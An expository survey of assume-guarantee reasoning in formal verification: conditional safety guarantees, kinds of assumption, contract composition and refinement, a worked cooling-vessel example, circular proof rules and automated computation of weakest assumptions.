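# Assume-guarantee reasoning and the assumptions behind a safety guarantee

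## What a conditional safety guarantee says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a computer checking every step, to show that hardware or software has a precisely stated property. Engineers have used it on operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries and aircraft controllers, and some researchers want to use it on advanced AI. The result is always conditional. A safety proof shows that a system behaves safely if certain things are true of the hardware it runs on, the people who operate it and the other machines it exchanges data with. In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers write down each component's guarantee and the conditions it depends on, then calculate which conditions remain when the components are combined into a single system.

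*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) considers an 8-bit adder, a small example that illustrates most of the vocabulary. The circuit takes two whole numbers x and y from 0 to 255 and must output (x + y) mod 256, their sum with the count wrapping round to 0 after 255. That formula is the *specification*, the precise statement of what the circuit must do. A theorem can't be proved directly about physical silicon, so the engineer also needs a *model*, a mathematical description that keeps whatever matters to the property and leaves out the rest. In this model, every wire carries a 0 or a 1 and every gate computes a fixed Boolean function. A *proof* is a logically valid argument that the model meets the specification, here for all 65,536 pairs of inputs. The *guarantee* is the property that the adder then has whenever the guarantee's assumptions hold.

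The adder's *environment* is everything it interacts with, including other circuits, people and the physical world. An *assumption* is a condition on the environment, the hardware, people or other components that the guarantee requires but the component does not itself ensure. For example, the adder cannot keep its own chip cool. Krentsel and colleagues point out that the specification and the model can both be exactly right for this one arithmetical property. Timing, power consumption, temperature and faults would each need more specification and more modeling, which could introduce new errors. A chip that overheats and outputs a wrong sum therefore does not contradict the proof.

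Every safety proof has the form "if A holds, then G holds", where A is the assumptions and G is the guarantee. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026), which presents a method for verifying programs on small industrial controllers, states its assumptions unusually clearly. The engineer supplies the program and a descriptor of the device, which lists how many bits the device uses for an integer and what range of values each input can deliver. If the integer width is correct and each listed range contains the true one, then every state the physical device can reach is also a state of the model, so a safety property verified for the whole model also holds on the device. If someone enters 32 bits for a 16-bit chip, a sum that fits in the model can overflow on the device. The proof doesn't cover what happens after that, so it gives no reason to expect the program to behave well, although it still may through luck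 or spare margin.

### Proofs about models, claims about systems

Logic cannot settle whether the descriptor is right about a particular chip. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, base their account of security proofs on the difference between deductive and empirical statements. A deductive statement is about an abstraction and follows from axioms by rules of logic. An empirical statement, which they also call inductive, is about the world and rests on observation. "The model of this kernel keeps two programs apart" is deductive. The owner of a computer cares about an empirical statement, such as "The computer in that rack will keep them apart next Tuesday."

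Their example is two lines of C code that check whether an index is smaller than the length of an array and, if so, read the element at that index. In a formal model of the processor's data cache, a small fast memory that holds recently used data, one can prove that these lines change only the parts of the cache that the named variables could occupy. Someone who asserted the same of a typical x86 processor in 2017 would have been wrong, despite having a correct proof. The Spectre attack, public since January 2018, exploits the fact that modern processors can read past the end of the array before the length check finishes, which leaves traces elsewhere in the cache. The theorem is still true of the original model, because no observation can refute a sound proof. A better model can include this speculative execution, but nothing guarantees that it also includes the next surprising feature of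 a processor.

So a second step has to carry the result from the model to the machine. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write that step as a formula for cyber-physical systems, meaning systems in which software controls something physical:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ reads "satisfies". On the left, m is the model, x is the material that went into building it, such as training data, and Ĝ is the abstract guarantee, which a proof can establish. On the right, w is the real system, e is its environment in operation, and G is the guarantee about the real world. The middle term links the two sides by requiring the assumption A to be true of u, which combines the model, data, system and environment. One common assumption, which involves all four, is that the data a system meets in operation follow the same distribution as the data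 used to train and calibrate it. Li and colleagues also require assumptions to be falsifiable. They rejected statements like "the environment behaves reasonably" because nothing could count as a violation.

Parts of A can themselves be proved. When one component relies on another, a proof about the second can discharge the assumption of the first. But this process has to end somewhere, leaving some assumptions unproved. Krentsel and colleagues argue that a formal description of the real world is itself a model, and that enlarging it only moves its boundary, so something important may still lie outside. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), citing a 1985 paper by Smith, similarly says that a proof connects a system to its model but does not cover the link between that model and reality.

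An assumption that has not been proved can still be supported by evidence, which may be strong or weak. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) describes verifying payment software as correct using a model of the environment for which no mechanical check exists. The evidence for that model is respectable. Each action in it cites the lines of source code it represents, and three of the failures it predicted appeared when the unmodified program ran. Yet the model, the code and the emulator could all be consistent with one another and still be wrong about the real environment. This happened once, and only a test against the production sandbox revealed it.

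### Kinds of assumption

An operator can make some assumptions true by changing a setting, while people can only hope that others hold. Murray and van Oorschot sort assumptions into three kinds, roughly by this difference.

Deployment constraints are under the operator's control. The standard example comes from seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs and a long published list of assumptions. The proof that seL4 prevents unwanted flows of information between programs requires the operator to switch off the delivery of device interrupts, which hardware uses to signal events, because the kernel does not isolate one program's interrupts from another's. Device drivers must then check their devices repeatedly for new events. This is a severe restriction for many systems, and the proof no longer applies if the operator turns interrupts back on.

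An operator cannot ensure that expectations about attackers hold. Khakpour and colleagues proved that on ARMv7 processors one process does not leak information to another whose memory is separate. Their processor model includes registers, memory and some other state, but no clock, so the result covers only attackers who cannot measure time, and real attackers can. Murray and van Oorschot treat expectations about attackers as a separate category partly because they create a moral hazard, in that a researcher whose proof fails can always rescue it by assuming a weaker attacker.

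Domain hypotheses are statements about the world that the operator cannot control. The most common is that the hardware meets its specification, but Rowhammer attacks show that this is often false. An attacker repeatedly accesses some memory cells to change the contents of others nearby. The usual formal model rules this out, because it allows a cell to change only when something writes to it.

People and AI components fit awkwardly into this scheme, so behavioral assumptions, which are conditions on what a person or a learned component will do, need their own category. Software engineering has long made this distinction for people. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* (2009) uses the example of a controller that releases a car's handbrake automatically when the driver sets off. "Handbrakes are never used below temperatures of –50°" is a hypothesis about the domain. The assumption that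 a driver who wants to start will press the accelerator is different because it prescribes conduct that the controller cannot enforce. Van Lamsweerde notes that such assumptions may call for written procedures that people then have to follow. Procedures help only to a degree, and *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, advises designers to assume that users will make errors, game the system and use it in unintended ways.

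With a learned component, the assumption might be that a vision network misses at most a certain share of pedestrians, or that a small change in its input can cause only a proportionately small change in its output. Researchers seldom write such assumptions down. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control, verification and runtime assurance of cyber-physical systems, published between 2014 and 2024. Of the labels they attached, 53.8% concerned modeling, mostly how the system was abstracted and whether the abstraction was faithful. Sensing and perception together accounted for 8.5%. Explicit assumptions about human behavior were rare, as were those about neural networks, even where a network was inside the control loop. The survey left out research on human interaction with such systems, so its low count for human behavior is weak evidence that researchers seldom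 state those assumptions. That exclusion does not explain the low count for neural networks, although the broad "abstraction" label may cover some of the missing cases.

### Load-bearing assumptions

A list of assumptions does not show which ones matter. An assumption is *load-bearing* if its failure would make the guarantee false or leave it without support. Some listed assumptions are not load-bearing, because the proof never uses them. A list can also omit assumptions that the whole guarantee depends on.

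The handbrake shows how easily the second thing happens. The controller can't detect what the driver wants. It receives a signal for engine speed, and its specification is to release the brake when that signal goes up. Proving that the software does this is easy. To conclude that the brake comes off only when the driver wants to leave, one must also assume that the engine speeds up only when the driver wants to leave. But as van Lamsweerde notes, an engine also speeds up when the air conditioner starts. If someone parks on a hill with the engine idling and turns on the air conditioning, the software will release the handbrake, as its specification requires. An engineer could check every line of the controller without finding the fault, because the fault is in the assumption about when engines speed up.

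### Guaranteed-safe AI

The most ambitious plan for conditional guarantees concerns AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of safety-critical AI supply a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, and outsiders can audit this certificate. In the strongest case the certificate is a proof that covers all inputs; otherwise it may be an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Researchers disagree about how much this approach can achieve. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on more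 than 100 conference participants, describes formal verification as giving a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions" but judges that existing methods could not yet provide strong assurance about the behavior of frontier systems.

Most of the assumptions enter through the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues regard this as a merit because every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs visible to others. It also lets the designer choose weaker assumptions. Nobody can predict exactly what a person will do, but the model can allow a set of possible behaviors, and the verifier must then check the specification against each. The guarantee still assumes that people's behavior stays within that set.

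The calculation can also include doubt about the model itself. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps, this bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on ε, which is another empirical assumption.

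The safety specification assumes that a formula captures what people care about. "Harm" is hard to define, so designers often use a measurable proxy, and a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once a capable system optimizes against the proxy. No verifier will detect this. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the same point about checking an AI system's steps one at a time while it runs, since a checked step does not supply a legitimate specification or establish the premises about the environment. The verifier itself requires the least trust. A program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that no human could read, so people need to understand only the checker. They still rely on that program, the definitions it works from and the hardware it runs on. These are part of the *trusted base*, which is everything a proof depends on but does not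 prove correct.

### Three questions to ask of a guarantee

Anyone who receives a conditional guarantee has to find out what it assumes, whether those assumptions hold where the system will run, and who needs to know about them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* raises nearly the same questions for software agents that act under agreed limits, along with the practical question of who takes responsibility if an assumption fails.

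Finding out what a guarantee assumes can require close study of the model behind it. The ARM processor model that Khakpour and colleagues used is about 7,000 lines long, and some of its assumptions are visible only to someone who works through those lines. The assumptions also need to be rechecked repeatedly, because hardware, software and habits change after the proof is finished. Dalrymple and colleagues want regulators and the public to be able to challenge the premises of a safety case, as they already can in other safety-critical industries. In software security, however, Murray and van Oorschot found that hardly anyone outside the certification labs had a reason to keep track of the assumptions.

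## Assume-guarantee contracts and how they combine

An engineer can track the assumptions of one component by hand, but a car or an aircraft has parts from many suppliers, so engineers need a method for tracking them all. A *contract* records one component's assumptions A and guarantee G as a pair, (A, G). Engineers can then track assumptions across components using a few operations on these pairs.

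### From preconditions to contracts

The idea comes from the study of computer programs. In 1969 Tony Hoare, building on work by Robert Floyd, described a piece of code by a *precondition*, which must hold before the code runs, and a *postcondition*, which then holds when it finishes. The precondition of a binary search is that the list is sorted, and the postcondition is that the search finds the item if it is there. If the list is unsorted, the search may return anything.

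Hoare's method suits programs that start, run undisturbed and stop. A brake controller keeps running and reacting to its surroundings, so a condition on its starting state is not enough. Filippidis and Murray (2018), in *Layering Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Hierarchical System Design*, trace several steps in how researchers extended the idea. In 1981 Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published rules for networks of processes that exchange messages. Under these rules, each process must behave correctly at its next step if its environment has behaved as assumed up to then. Cliff Jones worked on programs that share memory. His *rely* condition limits how other programs may change the shared variables, and his *guarantee* condition limits how the program itself may change them. In 1985 Amir Pnueli expressed such pairs in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what always or eventually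 happens.

Bertrand Meyer popularized the term "contract" in programming. In his *design by contract*, a routine's caller must establish its precondition, and its writer must ensure that it delivers its postcondition. This division of labor appealed to manufacturers who assemble other firms' parts. In a 2008 market survey, system integration and testing was the most commonly delayed task in automotive projects, at 63%. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues reproduce that survey in *Contracts for System Design* (2018) and blame many integration failures on incomplete descriptions of the conditions in which a supplier's part must work. Their monograph gathers the competing theories under one definition, in which a contract specifies the set of correct implementations of a component and the set of environments in which the component may legally run. They expect contracts to help most at the start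 of a project, when writing down assumptions can reveal that two parts are incompatible before anyone has built them.

### Contracts as sets of behaviors

In contract theory, a *behavior* is one complete history of a system, with a value for every variable at every moment, and a component is the set of behaviors it allows. Incer Romeo (2022), in *The Algebra of Contracts*, gives the example of an ideal amplifier that copies its input x to its output y. Ignoring time, the amplifier is the set of all pairs (x, y) with y = x. Joining two components gives the intersection of their sets, the behaviors that both allow. If a second amplifier copies y to z, the two together allow exactly the cases where x = y = z. A property is the set of acceptable behaviors. A component M has the property P when all its behaviors lie in P, written M ⊆ P.

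In a contract (A, G), both A and G are properties. A valid environment is one whose behaviors all lie in A. A valid implementation is a component M for which

M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

where ¬A is the set of all behaviors outside A. In words, everything the component can do must either satisfy the guarantee or happen in circumstances that violate the assumptions.

An implementation only has to stay within the set G ∪ ¬A, so replacing G with that set doesn't change which implementations or environments are valid. The result is called a *saturated* contract. For example, if a sensor is guaranteed to be accurate in moderate weather, its saturated guarantee is "the sensor is accurate or the weather is not moderate". The formulas below for combining contracts assume that every guarantee has this form, which makes them much shorter.

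One contract can replace another if it *refines* it. A saturated contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) when A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G, so that it allows at least the same environments and guarantees at least as much. For example, a system might use a sensor that works from −20 to 50 °C with an error of up to 2 °C. An engineer can replace it with a sensor that works from −40 to 60 °C with an error of up to 1 °C without rechecking the rest of the system, because the new sensor's contract refines the original. A laboratory instrument with an error of 0.1 °C is more accurate, but its contract does not refine the original if it works only between 10 and 30 °C.

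*Composition* yields the contract of a system from the contracts of its parts. For two saturated contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂), the composed contract has

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The formula for G is simple because, if both components satisfy their contracts, every behavior of the system satisfies both saturated guarantees. The formula for A is the union of two sets. The first, A₁ ∩ A₂, contains the behaviors in which both components get the conditions they need. The second, ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), contains the behaviors in which at least one component breaks its contract. Correctly built components never produce these behaviors, so the environment doesn't have to prevent them. Including them makes the system's assumption weaker and easier to meet, because the environment doesn't have to provide conditions that one component already guarantees to the other.

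The formula follows from Incer Romeo's definition of the composed contract, which is based on a principle of Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport. The composed contract is the smallest one in the refinement order that satisfies two conditions. First, correct parts must always implement the composed contract when joined. Second, in any environment the composed contract accepts, each part together with that environment must be a valid environment for the other part.

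### A worked example: the cooling vessel

Suppose a chemical plant has a heated vessel, a temperature sensor and a controller that can start a cooling pump. The sensor and the controller come with these contracts:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The ambient temperature is between −20 and 50 °C | Readings are within 2 °C of the vessel's true temperature |
| Controller | Readings are within 3 °C of the true temperature, and the pump starts within 5 seconds of the command | The vessel stays below 100 °C |

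The vessel starts cool, and the controller sends the command as soon as the reading reaches 80 °C. In the world model, the vessel heats by at most 2 °C per second and stops heating once the pump runs.

The controller's guarantee rests on a short calculation. When the reading reaches 80 °C, the true temperature can already be higher by the sensor's error, e. If the pump then takes d seconds to start, the vessel can gain another 2d degrees. So

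peak ≤ 80 + e + 2d

The controller's contract allows e = 3 and d = 5, which gives a peak of 80 + 3 + 10 = 93 °C. This is under 100 °C, so the guarantee follows. In the composed system, the sensor's error is at most 2 °C, so the peak falls to 92 °C.

The environment of the composed system only has to keep the ambient temperature in range and start the pump on time. Any behavior that meets these two conditions lies in the composed assumption, whether or not the readings are accurate. If the readings are within 2 °C, they are also within 3 °C, so both components' assumptions hold and the behavior lies in A₁ ∩ A₂. If the readings are off by more than 2 °C, the sensor has broken its guarantee while its assumption held, so the behavior lies in ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂). The sensor's guarantee therefore discharges the controller's assumption about readings, and the other two assumptions become assumptions of the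 composed system.

Assumptions stay on the list until something else discharges them. Suppose the plant buys a pump whose contract is "starts within 4 seconds if the mains supply is on". The pump's guarantee discharges the assumption that it starts within 5 seconds, but adds the assumption that the mains supply is on. The peak temperature drops to 90 °C, and the number of assumptions stays the same.

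Suppose the supplier replaces the controller with a model that needs readings accurate to within 1 °C. The sensor guarantees only 2 °C, so the discharge fails. Consider a mild day, a prompt pump and a reading that is off by 1.5 °C. The sensor is within its contract, but the controller's assumption is false, so its contract no longer requires it to do anything. By the formula above, the vessel would still peak at 92 °C if the new controller sent its command at 80 °C like the old one, but the supplier guarantees that command only when readings are within 1 °C. The plant would need a better sensor, a controller with a weaker assumption, or narrower assumptions of its own. For example, if the sensor's maker guaranteed an error of at most 1 °C between 10 and 30 °C, the controller's assumption would be discharged for a plant that stayed within that range.

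Matching guarantees to assumptions in this way can be necessary. In *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026) studied networks of controllers whose overall specification must hold unconditionally. They proved that the local contracts ensure this specification exactly when each part's required behavior falls within what its neighbors assume about it and no chain of these assumptions is circular.

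The vessel example also assumes that the vessel heats by no more than 2 °C per second. This limit is in neither contract because it belongs to the world model, which fixes the set of possible behaviors before anyone writes a contract. Composition can't recover an assumption that is missing from every component's contract. If the vessel heats at 4 °C per second, the peak is 80 + 2 + 20 = 102 °C and the guarantee is false, even though the ambient temperature, the readings and the pump are all as assumed. The guarantee holds only if the rate stays below 3.6 °C per second. An engineer can fix this by moving the heating limit from the model into the controller's assumption, so that composition includes it in the system's assumptions along with the other two. Incer Romeo notes that contracts begin only after the modeling decisions have been made, so someone has to check the model separately for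 such premises.

### Two readings of an assumption

Researchers use "assumption" in two easily confused senses. Under the *implication reading*, an assumption is only the "if" part of "if A, then G". Under the *obligation reading*, whoever assembles the system must also show that the component's surroundings satisfy the assumption. Cimatti and Tonetta (2014), in *Contracts-refinement proof system for component-based embedded systems*, adopt the obligation reading, which they trace to Meyer. They hold that the architecture is wrong if the environment does not satisfy a component's assumption, even if every component is faultless.

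The controller that needs readings within 1 °C shows the difference. Under the implication reading, its contract is "if readings are within 1 °C and the pump is prompt, the vessel stays below 100 °C". When a reading is off by 1.5 °C, the "if" part is false, and an implication with a false condition counts as true. The controller therefore satisfies its contract, and so does the sensor. Both suppliers can produce valid proofs without either proof showing that the two products are incompatible.

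*A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Graebener, Incer and Murray, 2025) defines three possible states for a contract. A contract is ACTIVE when its assumptions and guarantees both hold, FAIL when the assumptions hold but the guarantees don't, and IDLE when the assumptions are false. The implication from assumptions to guarantees is true in both the ACTIVE and IDLE states, so it can't distinguish a component that is meeting its guarantees from one that is no longer obliged to.

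Trying to prove that the whole system stays below 100 °C would expose the mismatch in the simple plant, because the proof needs the controller's guarantee, which isn't available. But if the vessel also has a relief valve that keeps it below 100 °C unaided, the proof succeeds using the valve alone. The controller could then be IDLE for the life of the plant without any check failing, and an owner who paid for two independent protections would have a guarantee from only one.

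Cimatti and Tonetta close this gap by requiring two kinds of proof whenever an engineer divides a system into parts:

- The contracts of the parts, given how the parts are connected, imply the contract of the system.
- For each part, the system's assumption and the contracts of the other parts imply that part's assumption.

The relief valve doesn't help prove the controller's own assumption. The engineer has to show that readings are within 1 °C whenever the ambient temperature is in range and the sensor meets its contract. This proof fails because the sensor's contract allows a reading that is off by 1.5 °C. The proof also fails if someone left a needed assumption out of the plant's contract. If that contract mentions the ambient temperature but not the pump, nothing implies that the pump starts within 5 seconds.

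*Using Contract-based Component Specifications for Virtual Integration Testing and Architecture Design*, by Damm, Hungar and colleagues, allows both readings in one contract. A *strong* assumption describes the conditions a component needs to operate at all, such as a power supply or a maximum temperature. A *weak* assumption describes the circumstances in which it provides a particular service. Both have the same logical role in the implication, but before anyone builds the parts, the integrator must also show that each strong assumption is covered by other parts' guarantees or the system's own strong assumption. This is a sensible compromise, since a component can offer an optional service that a given system never uses. However, someone has to decide which assumptions are strong, and the integrator doesn't have to check an assumption wrongly labeled weak.

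A formula alone doesn't show which condition its author meant as the assumption and which as the guarantee. Filippidis and Murray point out that "if A, then G" is logically equivalent to "if not G, then not A". For the vessel, "if the readings are accurate, the vessel stays below 100 °C" is equivalent to "if the vessel reaches 100 °C, the readings are inaccurate". Neither statement identifies accurate readings as something somebody has to provide. A contract keeps A as a separate item, even when saturation has already incorporated it into the guarantee, and so preserves the information about who is responsible for each condition.

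Engineering standards do not always provide the check. In SysML v2, a widely used language for modeling systems, a requirement means that if its assumed constraints hold, its required constraints hold too. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) observes that this is exactly a saturated contract. But SysML v2 does not define how requirements compose. It also lets an engineer specialize a requirement by adding assumptions, so the new version accepts fewer environments, which refinement forbids.

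Damera and colleagues also show how a component can meet all its own requirements and still violate its neighbors' assumptions. In their simulated warehouse robot, a perception system locates people by combining camera images with laser scans. Fast turns misalign the two, so the system guarantees its accuracy only below a certain turning speed. A new motion controller might follow its route and keep its distance from the reported positions of people, yet turn so fast that those positions are wrong. Testing the controller with idealized stand-ins for the other components cannot reveal this, because the stand-ins have no assumptions to violate. Damera and colleagues instead calculate the new component's requirement from the contracts around it, using an operation called the quotient.

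### Software that checks and computes contracts

*OCRA*, by Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta, describes a tool that generates the two kinds of proof automatically and passes them to a solver. The engineer writes contracts for the system and its parts in a readable form of temporal logic, and the tool returns a counterexample for each proof it finds to fail. In one test, Cimatti and Tonetta used it on an aircraft wheel-braking system that Damm and colleagues had already formalized. The brakes had to respond within 10 time units, assuming that two redundant pedal signals always agree and that the system never has more than one fault. The tool found inaccuracies in the earlier version, which left out some details of how the parts' contracts supported the system's. For systems that mix continuous physical change with discrete steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle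 every case, so the tool may find errors but be unable to prove that there are none.

OCRA checks a system contract that an engineer has already written. Computing that contract from the parts is harder, because the composition formula contains internal variables. In the vessel example, the composed assumption refers to the sensor's reading, but a useful contract for the plant should mention only the ambient temperature, the pump and the vessel. The correct way to remove the reading is to find the outside conditions that satisfy the composed assumption for every conceivable reading. For the original controller, these conditions are an ambient temperature in range and a pump that starts within 5 seconds. For the controller that needs readings within 1 °C, no outside conditions qualify, because a reading that is off by 1.5 °C is always possible. Benveniste and colleagues call a contract with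 no legal environment incompatible.

Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2024) introduced Pacti, an open-source Python package that automates this elimination. Graebener and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. One component takes an input i between 0 and 2 and guarantees that its output o satisfies o + i ≤ 3. The next component assumes o ≤ 5 and guarantees that its own output o′ satisfies o + 2o′ ≥ 6. Since i is at least 0, o can't exceed 3, which meets the second component's assumption. Pacti's combined contract keeps the condition on i, drops o and guarantees i − 2o′ ≤ −3, which follows from the two original guarantees. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) applies the method to two larger problems, a spacecraft rendezvous and an aircraft's thermal management system.

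The order of composition makes no difference in the algebra, but it can in the Pacti software. Graebener and colleagues explain that the program discards internal variables after each step, and a later step may need them.

Until recently Pacti also couldn't express properties over time, so it could handle "the pressure is below 5" but not "the pump eventually starts". *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extends it to a restricted temporal logic that covers starting conditions, conditions that always hold and conditions that keep recurring. One example is an emergency-braking system with a supervisor, a vehicle model and a component that predicts the clearance to an obstacle. The vehicle's contract assumes that the supervisor repeatedly commands motion, and the supervisor's guarantee satisfies this assumption. The supervisor's contract assumes that traffic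 keeps returning to a state with no hazard. No component can ensure this, so it is an assumption about the outside world. Removing the internal variables exactly can produce a formula outside the restricted logic, so Narter and colleagues use a conservative approximation. The resulting assumption may require more of the environment than necessary, but it is always sufficient.

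## Circular reasoning and computing the missing assumptions

In the cooling vessel, the controller relied on the sensor, but not vice versa. Components often depend on each other. In the warehouse robot, for example, the controller needs perception to locate people, and perception needs the controller to turn the robot slowly. If each component keeps its guarantee only while the other does, an engineer has to know whether the two assumptions can discharge each other or whether the argument is circular. The engineer also has to find the assumptions, and the right one is hard to guess for a component with hundreds of states.

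### The basic rule

The simplest assume-guarantee rule is not circular. Suppose component M₁ has property P whenever assumption A holds, and component M₂ satisfies A unconditionally. Then M₁ and M₂ together have property P. Any behavior of the combined system is a behavior of both components, so A holds because of M₂, and P therefore holds because of M₁.

The rule can greatly reduce the computation needed for verification. A *model checker* is a program that verifies a property by exploring every state a system can reach, and the number of states multiplies with each added component. Ten components with 100 states each can have 10²⁰ joint states. With the rule, the checker examines M₁ together with A, then M₂ by itself, without building the joint system.

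Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) show in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* that this rule is *complete*, meaning that it can prove every property that the joined system has. This is rather trivial, because one can always take A to be a full description of M₂, but then A is as complicated as M₂ and saves the checker no work. The rule is useful only if someone finds an A that is much simpler than M₂ and still strong enough to prove P.

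### When two components rely on each other

Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, explain the circular case with two programs. One controls a variable x and keeps copying y into it, while the other controls y and keeps copying x into it. Both variables start at 0. The first program guarantees that x is always 0, assuming that y is always 0, and the second guarantees that y is always 0, assuming that x is. Both variables do stay at 0, but this doesn't follow from the two guarantees if "assuming" means only logical implication.

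Suppose that x and y both jump to 1 at step 5. The "if" part of each contract is then false, so both contracts hold under the implication reading even though both variables have left 0.

Abadi and Lamport therefore read the contract more strictly. If the environment has satisfied the assumption through step n, the component must satisfy its guarantee through step n + 1. The extra step allows a proof by induction over time. Both variables are 0 at the start. If both have been 0 through step n, the first contract requires x to be 0 at step n + 1 because y has been 0 through step n, and the second contract requires y to be 0 at step n + 1 because x has been 0 through step n. Both variables therefore remain 0 at every step.

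Abadi and Lamport used the plain implication in earlier work and replaced it when they found this stricter form. The stricter form excludes no component that anyone could build. A component that satisfied the implication but not the stricter form would have to break its guarantee first and rely on its environment to break the assumption afterward, which would require predicting the future.

The induction fails for a different pair of guarantees. Let the first program guarantee that x eventually becomes 1, assuming that y eventually does, and let the second guarantee the same with x and y exchanged. The two copying programs also satisfy these contracts, since each will copy a 1 from the other if one ever appears. But both variables stay at 0 forever, and neither program breaks its contract at any step. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission that do not occur at any particular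 instant".

A system can violate a *safety property*, such as "the vessel stays below 100 °C", only at some definite moment. A *liveness property*, such as "the pump eventually starts", requires something to happen eventually. Suppose the plant's controller sends its command only after the pump reports that it is ready, and the pump reports this only after it receives a command. Each will act once the other does, so both wait and the vessel overheats.

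In practice, Abadi and Lamport's theorem applies only when components' assumptions about each other are safety properties. They advise engineers to move any "eventually" condition into the guarantee. For example, a queue's guarantee might be that it keeps delivering items if the receiver keeps acknowledging them. Someone must then show that the receiver keeps acknowledging items, without relying on the queue's guarantee.

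### Sound rules that miss true properties

A rule is *sound* if it never proves anything false. Abadi and Lamport proved their rule sound, and Namjoshi and Trefler then asked which true properties such rules fail to prove. They took a sound circular rule by Kenneth McMillan, which engineers had used on large systems, and found a simple example where it fails to prove a true property. Two programs each start with one token in the left hand and one in the right. At every step, each program passes its left-hand token to its own right hand and its right-hand token to the other program's left hand, so all four hands stay full.

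The two left hands are always full, but McMillan's rule cannot prove this if the programs guarantee nothing else. The first program's left hand at the next step depends on the second program's right hand, and neither guarantee mentions right hands. The guarantees therefore allow the second program to drop the token in its right hand. The proof works once each program also guarantees that its right hand is full. Similarly, in ordinary induction, mathematicians often have to prove a stronger statement than the one they want.

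Namjoshi and Trefler built this into a new circular rule. Each component gets an auxiliary guarantee in addition to the property it is supposed to have, and the other component may use that guarantee as an assumption. They proved that the rule is sound and complete, and that the auxiliary guarantees need to mention only variables the two components share, provided that the outside assumption also mentions only shared variables. So the missing assumption can always be found at the interface, without searching through the internals of both components. Proofs can be translated in either direction between the new rule and the basic, non-circular rule.

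They also claim that Abadi and Lamport's rule is incomplete. In their counterexample, one program keeps copying y into x, while the other keeps setting y to true and clears it only once x is true. Together they make x true again and again. The rule allows the first program to assume only what follows from the safety part of the specifications. Here that part is empty, so nothing rules out the first program copying "false" forever. Abadi and Lamport, however, had written that their rule is complete, adding that this "is of no significance". The two pairs probably disagree about what counts as using the rule. Treating the whole system as a single component lets the rule prove anything true, but the proof is then no longer divided between components.

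Maier (2003), in *Compositional circular assume-guarantee rules cannot be sound and complete*, appears to contradict Namjoshi and Trefler. Abd Elkader (2016), in *Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, resolves this using Maier's distinction between forward and backward reasoning. In forward reasoning, which Maier's impossibility result covers, an engineer starts from guarantees already proved about the components and infers a property of the system. In backward reasoning, as in Namjoshi and Trefler's rule, the engineer starts from the property the system should have and looks for auxiliary guarantees that would establish it. An engineer who joins finished parts using only their published contracts may therefore be unable to prove a true property of the resulting system. A proof does exist, but it requires someone to devise further assumptions.

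### Computing the weakest assumption

A computer can do some of the work of inventing assumptions. Model checking a component on its own traditionally means letting its environment do anything. Most components fail that test because they were designed for a more restricted environment. *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, 2002) presents a method that gives a more useful answer. If the component has the property in every environment, or can violate it in every environment, the method reports that. Otherwise, it returns an assumption that describes exactly the environments in which the property holds.

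The *weakest assumption* for a component M and a property P is the assumption A such that, for every environment E, E satisfies A if and only if M and E together satisfy P. A stronger assumption would exclude some environment in which P holds, and a weaker one would allow some environment in which P fails.

Their example is a program, the writer, that shares a variable with its environment. A mutex, a lock that only one party can hold at a time, protects the variable. The writer takes the lock, enters a "critical section" where it changes the variable, leaves the section and releases the lock. The property is that the writer and the environment are never in their critical sections together. The method finds the assumption in three steps:

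1. Join the writer, the mutex and the property into one state machine, with a special error state for violations. Hide the writer's own actions, since the environment cannot control them.
2. Work backward from the error state. If the writer can reach the error through hidden actions alone, mark the state it started from as an error too. For example, if the environment enters its critical section without the lock, the writer may take the lock and follow it in, and the environment can do nothing to prevent that. If this marking reaches the initial state, no environment can rule out a violation.
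3. Turn what remains into a machine that accepts exactly the sequences of environment actions that avoid the error, and allow anything in situations that can never arise.

The computed assumption is that the environment enters its critical section only while it holds the lock, as a programmer would have guessed. Giannakopoulou and colleagues then applied the method to the software that executes plans on K9, an experimental Mars rover at NASA. They had expected that the environment would have to protect every access to a certain shared variable with the lock, but the computed assumption was weaker because it accounted for values that the environment could never read while it held the lock.

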